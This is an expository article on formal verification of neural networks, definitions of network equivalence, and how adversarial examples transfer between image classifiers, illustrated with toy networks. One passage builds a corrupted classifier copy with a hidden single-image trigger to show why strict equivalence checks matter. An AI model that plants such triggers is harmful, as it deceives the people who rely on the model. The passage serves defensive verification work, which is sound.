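# Network equivalence and the transfer of adversarial examples between networks trained on different data

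## Classifiers, adversarial examples and formal verification

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that a neural network labels wrongly even though it differs only very slightly from one the network labels correctly. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another as well, which researchers call transfer. Two networks are equivalent if they give the same output on every input, so any adversarial example that fools one also fools the other. Equivalence is a very strict condition, and adversarial examples also transfer between networks that don't meet it. Research on how equivalence relates to transfer draws on machine learning for transfer experiments and on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, for methods of checking equivalence.

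### A classifier as a fixed function

A classifier assigns an input one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input is a vector x with one number per pixel. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels with values between 0 and 1. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies an activation function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces a class score for each label, and the network returns the label with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. Many networks also apply softmax, which converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 without changing the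 ranking of the classes. People read these numbers as probabilities or confidence.

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) describes a network as approximating an unknown function f, the labelling a human would give, from M labelled examples. The weights are fixed once training ends, so the trained network is an ordinary mathematical function that anyone can evaluate at any point.

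The training examples only loosely determine that function. MNIST has 60,000 training images, but there are 256 to the power 784, or roughly 10 to the power 1,888, possible images of that size with 256 grey levels per pixel. Nearly all of them are noise that no one would have reason to label, but the network labels them anyway. Two training sets from the same source can therefore produce functions that agree on ordinary digits but differ on other images.

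For example, a toy network might decide whether a two-pixel picture contains an edge, meaning that the left pixel x₁ is clearly brighter than the right pixel x₂. Its score for "edge" is max(0, x₁ − x₂) and its score for "no edge" is the constant 0.05, with ties going to "no edge". On the picture (0.6, 0.5), which a person has labelled "edge", the scores are 0.1 and 0.05, so the network is right, with a margin of 0.05. Training produced the constant, and different borderline pictures in the training set might have moved it to 0.03 or 0.08.

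### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input x + τ that the network mislabels, where x is an input it labels correctly and τ is a small perturbation. The most common measure of the size of τ is the maximum norm, ‖τ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation radius ε is the largest size permitted, so ‖τ‖∞ ≤ ε. In the toy example, darkening the left pixel by 0.03 and brightening the right one by 0.03 gives (0.57, 0.53). The "edge" score drops to 0.04 and the label flips, so this is an adversarial example at radius ε = 0.03.

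In *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of attacks and defences, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) instead define the problem as finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For the toy picture, this is 0.025, half the margin, because the two pixels can move in opposite directions. An attack at a fixed radius succeeds exactly when the radius is at least this large.

Real images have far more pixels, which is much of why small perturbations can change their labels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph. They used a perturbation of radius 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Their explanation starts from a single weighted sum with n inputs and weights of average size m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's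 sign shifts the sum by εmn. Doubling the number of pixels therefore doubles the shift without changing the perturbation's maximum norm.

From this they derived a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the training loss J (the quantity that training tries to make small) changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction makes the loss worse:

τ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

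On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Although ε is a quarter of the brightness range, people still read the altered digits easily because MNIST digits are almost pure black and white. Random noise of the same size does much less harm, because its effects on the weighted sum tend to cancel. Safety tests that use random variations can therefore miss these errors.

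An adversarial example made for one network, the source, may also fool a second network, the target, that learned the same task from different data. In the toy, (0.57, 0.53) also fools a second network whose constant is 0.08 but not one whose constant is 0.03, although all three networks label the original picture correctly. Goodfellow and his co-authors noted that networks trained on different subsets of the data often mislabel the same adversarial example. That observation covers only the inputs that were tried, and any broader claim needs a proof.

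### From testing to proof

Testing a network on chosen inputs can expose an error, but a million passed tests still leave nearly all of those 10 to the power 1,888 images untried. Narodytska (2018) similarly notes in *Formal Analysis of Deep Binarized Neural Networks* that query-based methods scale to large networks but give no formal guarantee, whereas an exact encoding of the network as a formula lets a solver reason about all inputs at once.

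A proof needs an exact statement to prove. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out that nobody can define mathematically what makes an image a cat, so nobody can prove that a cat recogniser is correct in general. However, one can state a condition on the inputs (a precondition) and a condition that the outputs must then meet (a postcondition). "Every image within 0.1 of this picture gets the label cat" has that form. So does "these two networks give the same label", which doesn't require a definition of a cat.

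The verifier then looks for a violation. It writes the precondition, the network and the negation of the postcondition as constraints, and asks whether any assignment of numbers satisfies all of them together. For the toy picture (0.6, 0.5) and a radius of 0.03 the constraints are:

- the region: 0.57 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.63 and 0.47 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.53
- the network: z = x₁ − x₂, with s = z if z > 0, and s = 0 if z ≤ 0
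- the negated property: s ≤ 0.05

One solution is x₁ = 0.57, x₂ = 0.53, s = 0.04. It is a counterexample, an input on which the property fails, and here it is also an adversarial example. With a radius of 0.02, the smallest possible s is 0.58 − 0.52 = 0.06, so no solution exists. This proves that none of the infinitely many pictures in that region changes the label.

Most of this work uses three kinds of solver, and *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) briefly describes each.

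Satisfiability (SAT) solvers take a formula whose variables can only be true or false and search for values that make it true. They try a value for one variable, derive what follows from it and, on reaching a contradiction, record the reason as a new constraint before backtracking. SAT solvers suit binarized networks because almost all the weights and activations in these networks are +1 or −1.

In satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the formula can contain statements such as x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.05 in place of true-or-false variables. A SAT solver first chooses which statements should hold, and a second procedure checks whether any real numbers satisfy that choice. If none do, the SAT solver receives the conflict as a new constraint.

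Mixed integer programming minimises or maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU network, each ReLU has a variable that is 0 or 1, depending on whether the ReLU passes its input through or outputs zero. The solver first lets these variables take fractional values, which gives a quick bound on the answer. It then splits the problem into branches by setting one of them to 0 or 1, and discards any branch that cannot beat the best solution found so far.

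Verifiers usually minimise the difference between the true class's score and another class's score. If this difference stays above zero for every other class and every input in the region, the predicted label cannot change. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) states the check in this form.

ReLUs make verification slow. Once the solver knows which side of zero each ReLU's input falls on, only linear constraints remain, and those are fairly easy to solve. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of sides. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe how their SMT-based solver, Reluplex, postpones the choice of sides. It works on the linear part first and uses the bounds it derives there to show that many ReLUs can only be on one side. Its running time is still exponential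 in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers avoid this exponential search by computing an outer bound on the network's possible outputs. A tight enough bound proves robustness, but with a loose bound the verifier fails to certify some robust inputs, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes.

Most verification encodings treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network rounds at every step. Albarghouthi cites work showing that a network verified over the reals may not be robust when its computations are rounded. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) also discusses this gap between theoretical and deployed networks.

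### Local and global robustness

Robustness is the property verifiers check most often, and it has two scopes. F(x) is the label the network gives to x, ℓₓ is the true label, and X is the set of all permitted inputs. Narodytska defines the two scopes as follows.

- Local: F is locally ε-robust at x if F(x + τ) = ℓₓ for every τ with ‖τ‖∞ ≤ ε.
- Global: F is globally ε-robust if this holds at every x in X.

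The toy network is locally robust at (0.6, 0.5) for a radius of 0.02 but not for 0.03. A local result covers only one small box around one known input. Designers want to know whether the network is robust in all the relevant boxes, but most local verifiers check them one at a time, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

The global definition includes the case τ = 0, so it requires perfect accuracy on every input. No one has a formula for the true label, so verifiers compare the network with itself and require that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) explains why no network that uses more than one label can meet this requirement. On a path from an image labelled 3 to an image labelled 7, taken in steps smaller than ε, the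 label must change at some step. In the toy example, (0.551, 0.5) is an edge and (0.549, 0.5) is not.

The property therefore has to be weakened. Katz and his co-authors let neighbouring inputs have different labels and require only that no class score changes by more than a set amount between them. Athavale and her co-authors still require the labels to match, but ignore inputs on which the network is unsure. In the newer of their two versions, a violation needs two neighbouring inputs with different labels and high confidence on both. If the threshold is 80%, a dog image labelled "dog" at 95% can have a neighbour labelled "cat" at 60% without violating the property, on the reasoning that a careful user would reject the second answer anyway.

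Even with an attainable definition, the global check takes far more computation than the local one, partly because it covers a larger region. Within 0.02 of the toy picture, x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.06 and 0.14, so the ReLU always passes its input through and the solver can treat it as linear. Over all possible pictures, the difference runs from −1 to 1, so the solver must also consider the case where the ReLU outputs zero. The global check also leaves both inputs free, so Katz and colleagues had to encode two copies of the network, one for each input. This doubles the number of ReLUs and squares the worst-case number of combinations, from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰ for a network with 300 ReLUs. In 2017 their solver could handle local robustness for networks of several hundred nodes, but global robustness for only a few dozen. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the solver, likewise reports global proofs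 only on small networks.

Local checks can also be slow, and their running time is hard to predict. Katz and his co-authors checked five inputs to an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, looking for jumps in the class scores at a radius of 0.018. Run sequentially, the checks took anywhere from 5 seconds to more than ten hours.

The gap between local and global verification has narrowed but not closed. Athavale and her co-authors reported in 2026 that local tools could handle thousands of neurons, while the previous tool for their kind of global robustness could handle 15 ReLUs. Their own tool handles 500 by tracking bounds on the difference between the two runs as well as bounds on each run, but this result holds under fairly narrow conditions. For the largest network, the tool completed proofs at a radius of 0.001 for every confidence threshold tried, from 0.6 up, but at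 0.01 it ran out of time or memory on several of the lower thresholds. For a collision-avoidance network of the same kind as Katz's, the "global" domain was a box covering only part of the input range, and the proof under the stricter definition took 182 seconds at a threshold of 0.99 and nearly two hours at 0.7.

Equivalence checking faces much the same difficulties. It also puts two networks into one problem, and it can cover a small box of inputs or every input. It runs two networks with different weights on the same input, whereas global robustness runs one network on two inputs. Athavale and colleagues built their tool by adapting a method originally made for equivalence checking.

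## What it means for two networks to be equivalent

Most definitions of equivalence come from work on modified copies of a network. An engineer shrinks a trained network to fit on a small device, or retrains it, and wants to know whether the new version still behaves like the old one. The definitions refer only to inputs and outputs, so they also apply to two networks trained separately on different data.

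### Exact equivalence

The strictest definition is also the shortest. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, call two networks F₁ and F₂ equivalent if

F₁(x) = F₂(x) for every x in X,

where X is the domain, the set of inputs that count.

How strict this condition is depends on what F(x) is. The binarized networks in their paper return only a label, so two of them are equivalent if their labels always agree. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) applies the same condition to networks that return the whole vector of class scores. Two such networks are not equivalent if the score of a losing class differs by even 0.001 on a single input.

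The toy edge detector shows how much the two readings of equivalence can differ. If one version has a "no edge" score of 0.05 and another has 0.08, their score vectors differ on every picture, but their labels differ only when the brightness difference x₁ − x₂ is above 0.05 and at most 0.08. This happens for about 2.8% of pictures if all pairs of brightness values are equally likely.

### Conditions on inputs and outputs

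Leofante and colleagues give equivalence a more general logical form, with a precondition on the input and a postcondition on both outputs. For networks ν and ν′ it is:

for all x, y, w: (pre(x) ∧ y = ν(x) ∧ post(y) ∧ w = ν′(x) ∧ post(w)) ⟹ y = w

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⟹ means "implies". The clauses are:

- pre(x): the input is one that counts, for instance because every pixel lies between 0 and 1.
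- y = ν(x) and w = ν′(x): y and w are the two networks' outputs on that same input.
- post(y) and post(w): both outputs meet some stated condition.
- y = w: if all of the above holds, the outputs are equal.

A verifier has to prove the postcondition of a robustness property, but in this formula the postconditions are in the "if" part, so the verifier assumes them. A counterexample must therefore satisfy the precondition and both postconditions and still give y ≠ w.

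Suppose the postcondition is "the highest score is at least 0.9", and on some image one network returns (0.95, 0.05) and the other returns (0.15, 0.85). The networks assign different labels, but the image is not a counterexample because the second output fails the postcondition. A postcondition can also make the formula trivial. If the outputs are labels and the postcondition is "the label is 7", any two networks satisfy the formula, because two outputs that are both 7 are equal. If the postcondition is always true, it excludes no inputs, and the formula becomes exact equivalence on the inputs that satisfy pre(x).

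Until recently, the common file format for verification queries could not directly express any of this. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 of the format assumed a single network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, people first merged them into one model file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. In version 2.0, a query can declare several networks and constrain the inputs and outputs of each.

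### Tolerance equivalence and top-1 equivalence

Equality of real-valued scores is more than most users need, and there are two common ways to relax it. Tolerance equivalence requires the score vectors to be close:

‖F₁(x) − F₂(x)‖ < δ for every x in X.

Many papers call this ε-equivalence, where ε is a tolerance on outputs, not a perturbation radius on inputs. The size of δ means little unless the norm is stated. Eleftheriadis and her co-authors list three norms: the sum of the absolute differences over all classes, the Euclidean distance, and the maximum norm, which is the largest difference in any one class. If two networks with ten classes differ by 0.01 in every score, the maximum norm is 0.01 but the sum is 0.1.

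Two networks are top-1 equivalent if they rank the same class first on every input in X, regardless of the size of the scores. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) consider tolerance equivalence particularly suitable for regression, where the network predicts a quantity, and top-1 equivalence especially useful for classification. Eleftheriadis and her co-authors also define a stricter version in which the first k classes must appear in the same order. The scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) meet this condition for every k, since both put class 2 first, then class 1, then class 3.

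Exact equivalence of the scores implies both relaxed notions, but neither relaxed notion implies the other. Suppose two networks return (0.50, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.50) on some input. Each score differs by only 0.01, yet the networks pick different classes. If they return (10, 0) and (1, 0) instead, they pick the same class, but the first score differs by 9.

The second pair also shows that the meaning of a tolerance depends on where we measure the output. After softmax, (10, 0) becomes roughly (1.00, 0.00) and (1, 0) becomes (0.73, 0.27), so the difference shrinks from 9 to 0.27. The raw scores (10, 0) and (110, 100) differ by 100 in each entry but have exactly the same softmax output. A tolerance is therefore hard to interpret if we don't know whether it applies before or after softmax.

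Top-1 equivalence has a smaller ambiguity in how it treats ties. Albarghouthi's textbook assumes there are none, while Eleftheriadis and her co-authors give a tie to the class with the lower index. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) defines the condition with "greater than or equal", so any class with the highest output in the first network, even if tied, must also have the highest output in the second, even if tied. The order of the networks therefore matters. If the first returns (0.6, 0.4) and the second (0.5, 0.5), the condition holds, because class 1 has the highest output in the first and ties for it in the second. If the networks are swapped, the condition fails, because class 2 ties for the highest output in the first but has the lower output in the second.

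Relaxing the definition doesn't make the worst case easier to check. For ReLU networks, Teuber and his co-authors showed in 2021 that finding a violation of tolerance equivalence is NP-complete, and in 2024 they proved the same for top-1 equivalence. Roughly, anyone can confirm a proposed violation quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

### When close scores force the same label

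Tolerance equivalence does guarantee the same label on inputs where one of the networks has a large enough margin. Suppose two networks f and g are tolerance equivalent with tolerance δ in the maximum norm. Let k be the class that f ranks first on some input x, let j be any other class, and write fₖ and fⱼ for their scores. Every score moves by less than δ between the two networks, so

gₖ > fₖ − δ and gⱼ < fⱼ + δ.

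Subtracting the second from the first gives

gₖ − gⱼ > (fₖ − fⱼ) − 2δ.

The gap fₖ − fⱼ is at least the margin of f at x. If that margin exceeds 2δ, the right-hand side is positive for every j, and g also ranks k first. The factor of 2 is needed because the highest score can fall by up to δ while another class's score rises by up to δ.

With δ = 0.01, a margin of 0.03 guarantees that f and g assign the same label, but a margin of 0.018 does not. For example, f could return (0.509, 0.491) and g (0.4995, 0.5005), which changes the label even though each score differs by only 0.0095. The threshold also depends on the norm. If δ limits the sum of the differences, a margin above δ is enough, because the fall in one score and the rise in the other cannot total more than δ. For the Euclidean distance, the threshold is √2·δ.

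The same argument works with f and g exchanged. Tolerance-equivalent networks can therefore disagree about the label only on inputs where both have a margin of at most 2δ, close to the boundary between two classes. The edge detectors with constants 0.05 and 0.08 are tolerance equivalent for δ = 0.04, which allows disagreement at margins up to 0.08. They actually disagree only at margins of 0.03 or less, because they differ in only one of their two scores.

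### Chains of networks

In mathematics, an equivalence relation must be transitive: if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Exact equivalence is transitive, and so is top-1 equivalence with a fixed rule for ties. Eleftheriadis and her co-authors point out that their approximate notions need not be.

Tolerance equivalence is not transitive. For example, suppose three edge detectors have "no edge" constants of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.11, and δ = 0.04. The first and second differ by 0.03 on every picture, as do the second and third, so both pairs are tolerance equivalent. The first and third are not, because they differ by 0.06.

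This matters to anyone who updates a network repeatedly and compares each version only with the one before. If each update changes the scores by less than δ, then after n updates the scores are only guaranteed to differ from the original's by less than nδ. Ten updates at 0.01 could add up to a difference of almost 0.1. Checking that every version stays within δ of the original avoids this drift.

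Postconditions in the "if" part can break transitivity more severely. If network B's outputs violate the postcondition on every input, there are no inputs on which to compare B with another network. The formula then holds between A and B and between B and C, however different A and C are.

### Same function, different weights

All of these definitions compare functions, and the same function can come from many sets of weights. Eleftheriadis and her co-authors use a small example network with two hidden units:

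h₁ = max(0, −2x₁ + x₂ + 1), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units with values h₁ and h₂, and two output scores, 2h₁ − h₂ + 2 and −h₁ − 2h₂ + 2. If the hidden units swap places and each keeps its incoming and outgoing connections, all eight weights in the network's weight matrices change, but the function stays the same. For example, both versions return (0, −2) on the input (1, 0). A layer with ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. ReLU networks also allow rescaling, since doubling a unit's constant and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. A large distance between two networks' weights is therefore not evidence that they compute different functions.

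This holds only over the real numbers. With rounding, the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A reordered copy of a large network can therefore produce different outputs from the original when it runs, even though the two are equivalent in exact arithmetic. Roy and colleagues list the lack of number types among the faults of the old query format, because without them it was unclear whether a result applied to real or rounded arithmetic.

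Engineers who rewrite a model's code also need to know whether the new implementation computes the same function as the old one. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) calls this implementation equivalence. Its system, Emerge, merges the two graphs of operations and groups the nodes that compute the same thing, using rewrite rules that each equate two expressions. This suits two programs that run the same trained weights, but it offers no obvious help with two separately trained networks, because there is no reason to expect their intermediate values to match.

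Identical weights don't guarantee equivalence either if the inputs are prepared differently. Narodytska and her co-authors give the case of applying two preprocessing steps in different orders before the same network. One step might double the brightness of each pixel, up to a maximum of 1, and the other might subtract 0.1, down to a minimum of 0. If the pixels are (0.6, 0.5), doubling first gives (1, 1) and then (0.9, 0.9), in which the toy network detects no edge. Subtracting first gives (0.5, 0.4) and then (1, 0.8), in which it detects an edge.

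### A copy altered on one input

Narodytska and her co-authors also mention copies that an adversary has corrupted. An extreme version takes few extra units to build. Let the pixels be whole numbers from 0 to 255, pick one 784-pixel image x*, and add a unit that computes

t(x) = max(0, 1 − Σᵢ |xᵢ − x*ᵢ|).

On x*, t is 1. Any other image differs from x* by at least one grey level in at least one pixel, so t is 0. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, for a total of 1,569. If the copy adds 1000·t to the score for the digit 3, it matches the original on every image except x*, which it labels 3 as long as the original scores are well below 1000.

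No ordinary test would reveal the change, because a test set has a negligible chance of containing x*. But the copy isn't exactly equivalent to the original, or tolerance equivalent for any δ up to 1000. If the original gave x* some other label, the two networks aren't top-1 equivalent either. If pixels can take real values, the trigger covers a tiny region around x*, since t is also positive on images that differ from x* by less than one grey level in total.

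Someone worried about a planted trigger needs a definition this strict. It is less informative for two networks trained on different data. None of the definitions measures how often two networks disagree, so a pair that disagrees on one image and a pair that disagrees on half of them are both "not equivalent".

### Which inputs count

Every definition above applies to every x in X, so a smaller X gives a weaker property. Removing x* from X makes the altered copy exactly equivalent to the original again.

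The broadest domain for images is every possible array of pixels. Narodytska and her co-authors define the domain as all vectors of whole numbers, and they restrict each pixel to a valid range in the formula they give to a SAT solver. Two networks can be equivalent on whole-number pixels but not on real-valued ones. For example, edge detectors with constants 0.048 and 0.050 agree on all 65,536 pictures with two 8-bit pixels, because no two 8-bit brightness values differ by an amount between those constants. They disagree on the real-valued picture (0.549, 0.5).

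Albarghouthi considers agreement on every possible input "highly unlikely in practice". Since most pixel arrays are noise, he suggests requiring agreement only near a finite set S of known images. Under his definition, f and g must assign the same label when each receives its own variant of the same image in S, provided that each variant differs from the image by at most 0.1 per pixel.

This property also requires each network to give a constant label throughout each region. If the variant given to g is fixed while the other varies, f must give every variant the same label, and the same reasoning applies to g. A network whose label changes within a region is therefore not equivalent even to an exact copy of itself. The toy network is an example, since it labels (0.6, 0.5) an edge but not (0.57, 0.53). Giving both networks the same variant removes this requirement and leaves a local check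 of top-1 equivalence.

*CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) uses regions of this kind for quantized networks, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. It assumes that the original network gives the right label throughout the region and checks whether the quantized copy does too. A local check can also measure how far agreement extends. According to Teuber and colleagues, the earlier tool MILPEquiv can find the largest radius around a known input within which two networks are equivalent, but it worked well only on small cases, such as a pair of digit classifiers with 64-pixel inputs and 84 ReLUs in total. Confidence-based equivalence, which accounts for a network's confidence in its answer, is intended for much larger regions.

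A third option is to define the domain with a generative model, which turns a vector of random numbers into an image. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use such a model to define global robustness for a single classifier. They draw a random vector and require that, with high probability, the classifier correctly labels the images generated from all vectors close to it. They don't define equivalence this way, but one could do so by requiring two classifiers to give the same label to the generated images. Requiring this only with high probability, rather than for every random vector, would allow rare disagreements such as the single trigger.

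The generated images are mostly realistic. When Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, they counted 96 as correctly identified and the other four as rubbish or misidentified. They also found that two generators trained on disjoint sets of about 17,000 images per digit gave nearly the same results for every classifier. Changing the kinds of training image had a larger effect. Classifiers that scored above 99% on the usual test set scored between 92.8% and 97.7% on images from a generator whose training digits included rotated, sheared and shifted copies. The scope of a guarantee over generated images therefore depends on the kinds of image the generator was trained on.

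This is a serious limitation for adversarial examples. Fijalkow and Gupta contrast their generated images with the output of most attacks, which add noise or modify individual pixels and produce unrealistic pictures. A generator trained on clean digits may never produce such pictures, so agreement on its images would not show whether the networks also agree on them. A region that contains every perturbation up to radius ε around a known image includes these pictures by construction, but only for the images someone has chosen.

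## What equivalence implies about transfer, and what it does not

Equivalence depends only on whether two networks agree, whether or not they are correct. If both label a photograph of a cat "dog", they are equivalent on that input. Transfer also depends on the correct answer, because it concerns inputs that both networks get wrong.

### Transfer and its direction

Suppose an attacker makes an adversarial example x + τ for a source network F and then tries it on a target network G. The true label of x is ℓ, F labels x correctly, and F(x + τ) ≠ ℓ. The example transfers if G(x + τ) ≠ ℓ as well. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) similarly defines transferability as the ability of an adversarial example designed for one model to deceive another.

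*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes transfer between models trained on the same dataset, or on different subsets of it, from transfer between learning techniques and between tasks. Yuan and colleagues rank transfer between networks that have the same architecture but were trained on different data as the easiest kind.

Same-label transfer is stricter because it requires both networks to give the same wrong label, so that F(x + τ) = G(x + τ) ≠ ℓ. All transfer is same-label when there are two classes, since only one label is wrong. With ten digits, the source might classify a perturbed 4 as a 9 while the target classifies it as a 1.

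In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label t in advance and looks for a perturbation τ such that F(x + τ) = t. Targeted transfer means that G(x + τ) = t too. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), Liu and colleagues found that, for large models, untargeted examples that transfer are easy to find, but the target network rarely gives targeted examples their chosen label. Any example that F labels t and G does not is a counterexample to top-1 equivalence.

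The transfer rate is the share of a set of the source's adversarial examples that transfer to the target. It depends on which network is the source and on how the attacker chose the set. The edge detectors from the earlier sections show both effects. For the picture (0.6, 0.5) and a radius of 0.03, the brightness difference x₁ − x₂ is 0.1 before the attack and can end up anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16. The detector with constant 0.05 misses the edge when the difference is 0.05 or less, and the detector with constant 0.08 misses it when the difference is 0.08 or less. Every adversarial example of the 0.05 detector therefore transfers to the 0.08 detector, but an adversarial example of the 0.08 detector transfers to the 0.05 detector only if it lowers the difference to 0.05 or less.

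With the 0.08 detector as the source, the rate depends on the attack:

- The fast gradient sign method uses the whole radius and produces (0.57, 0.53), which fools both detectors.
- An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops at (0.59, 0.51), which fools only the source.
- If the attacker picks perturbations uniformly at random and keeps those that fool the source, one in sixteen also fools the target.

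So the transfer rate at this picture is 1, 0 or 1/16 for the same two networks in the same direction, depending on the attack and the radius, and a rate reported without them means little.

The target's ordinary errors can inflate the rate too. A network that mislabels x will often also mislabel x + τ. Counting only images that both networks label correctly avoids this.

### Three statements about one image

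A proof about transfer must cover every allowed perturbation, not only those tried in an experiment. One might want to prove several properties. Fix an image x with label ℓ and a radius ε, and let τ range over all perturbations with ‖τ‖∞ ≤ ε for which x + τ is still a valid image.

- **Shared failure:** for some τ, F(x + τ) ≠ ℓ and G(x + τ) ≠ ℓ.
- **Full transfer from F to G:** for every τ, if F(x + τ) ≠ ℓ then G(x + τ) ≠ ℓ.
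- **No shared failure:** for every τ, F(x + τ) = ℓ or G(x + τ) = ℓ.

Shared failure and no shared failure are negations of each other, so exactly one is true. Finding one perturbation that fools both networks proves shared failure. Testing cannot prove either of the statements that begin "for every τ", however many tests are run.

Only full transfer depends on which network is the source. At (0.6, 0.5) with radius 0.03, full transfer holds from the 0.05 detector to the 0.08 detector. It fails in the other direction because (0.58, 0.52) fools only the 0.08 detector. Shared failure holds for this pair in both directions.

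If the source is robust at x, the "if" part of full transfer is never true, so full transfer holds vacuously, whatever the target does. The detector with constant 0.03 is robust at this picture and radius, because the difference never falls below 0.04. Full transfer therefore holds from that detector to every other network, including one that makes no mistakes, even though the detector shares no failure with any of them. Full transfer implies shared failure if F has at least one adversarial example within the radius, and otherwise gives no information about shared weaknesses.

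Full transfer of adversarial examples from G to F is useful even in the vacuous case, because it lets a robustness proof carry over from F to G. If someone has proved F robust at x, then G must be robust there too, since any perturbation that fooled G would also fool F.

A proof that two networks never misclassify the same perturbed version of x would help someone who runs them side by side and rejects any image on which they disagree. At least one network is right on each perturbed version, so if they agree, both output the correct label ℓ. This holds even if neither network is robust.

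The general equivalence formula from Leofante and colleagues doesn't capture full transfer. It requires the two networks' outputs to be equal whenever both satisfy the same postcondition. Swapping the networks therefore changes nothing, but full transfer can hold in only one direction. If the precondition is "within ε of x" and the postcondition is "the label is not ℓ", the formula requires the networks to give the same wrong label whenever both are wrong, so two networks that are never wrong on the same input in that region satisfy it trivially.

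### From equivalence to transfer

The proof that equivalence implies transfer takes a few lines. Suppose F(z) = G(z) for every z in the domain X, where the outputs are labels. Let x + τ be an adversarial example of F, with x and x + τ both in X, and let m be the wrong label that F gives it. Then

G(x + τ) = F(x + τ) = m ≠ ℓ,

so the example transfers with the same wrong label. Since G(x) = F(x) = ℓ, it is also an adversarial example of G in its own right. Exchanging F and G gives the other direction. The transfer rate is 1 both ways for every attack and every radius, provided that the perturbed images stay in the domain and there are adversarial examples to count.

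This uses only the labels, so top-1 equivalence is enough (with a fixed rule for ties).

The assumption that x + τ lies in X needs the most care. Agreement on a test set doesn't show that the networks agree on perturbed copies of the test images. A proof over whole-number pixels doesn't cover an attack that outputs fractional values, unless someone rounds the result and checks that it still fools the source network. The equivalence must also hold between the networks as they are run, since an attack computed for real-valued weights can fail on a copy with rounded weights.

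Equivalence doesn't imply that there are any adversarial examples to transfer. Two equivalent networks might both be robust at x, and then full transfer holds vacuously in both directions.

Training data doesn't appear in the proof. It matters only to whether the premise is true, that is, whether two networks trained on different data ever compute the same function.

### An example with ten inputs

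A small example shows that adversarial examples can transfer between networks that are not equivalent, and that we cannot infer the transfer rate from a failed equivalence check.

The inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 9. The true class is A for 0 to 4 and B for 5 to 9. The perturbation radius is 1, so an input can move by at most one step. Three classifiers label the inputs as follows.

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
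|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B |
| F₁ | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| F₂ | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| F₃ | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B | A |

F₁ makes one mistake, at 4, and its only adversarial example is the move from 3 to 4. The move from 5 to 4 doesn't count because the definition uses the starting point's label, which is B, and F₁ outputs B at 4. F₂ also makes one mistake, at 5, and its only adversarial example is the move from 6 to 5.

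F₁ and F₂ agree on eight of the ten inputs, and each is 90% accurate. F₁'s only error is on input 4 and F₂'s is on input 5, so neither adversarial example transfers, and the transfer rate is 0 of 1 in each direction.

F₃ misclassifies 4, as F₁ does, and also misclassifies 9. It has two adversarial examples, one from 3 to 4 and one from 8 to 9. F₁ and F₃ are not equivalent, because they disagree at 9. But the adversarial example of F₁ transfers to F₃, so the transfer rate from F₁ to F₃ is 1 of 1. From F₃ to F₁, the example at 4 transfers and the one at 9 does not, so the rate is 1 of 2.

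An equivalence check returns "not equivalent" for both pairs, although the transfer rate from F₁ is 0 for one and 1 for the other. Counting the disagreements doesn't help much to predict the rate either. F₁ and F₃ agree on nine inputs, and the rate is 1. F₁ also agrees with a perfect classifier on nine inputs, but the rate is 0 because the perfect classifier correctly labels 4, the adversarial example of F₁.

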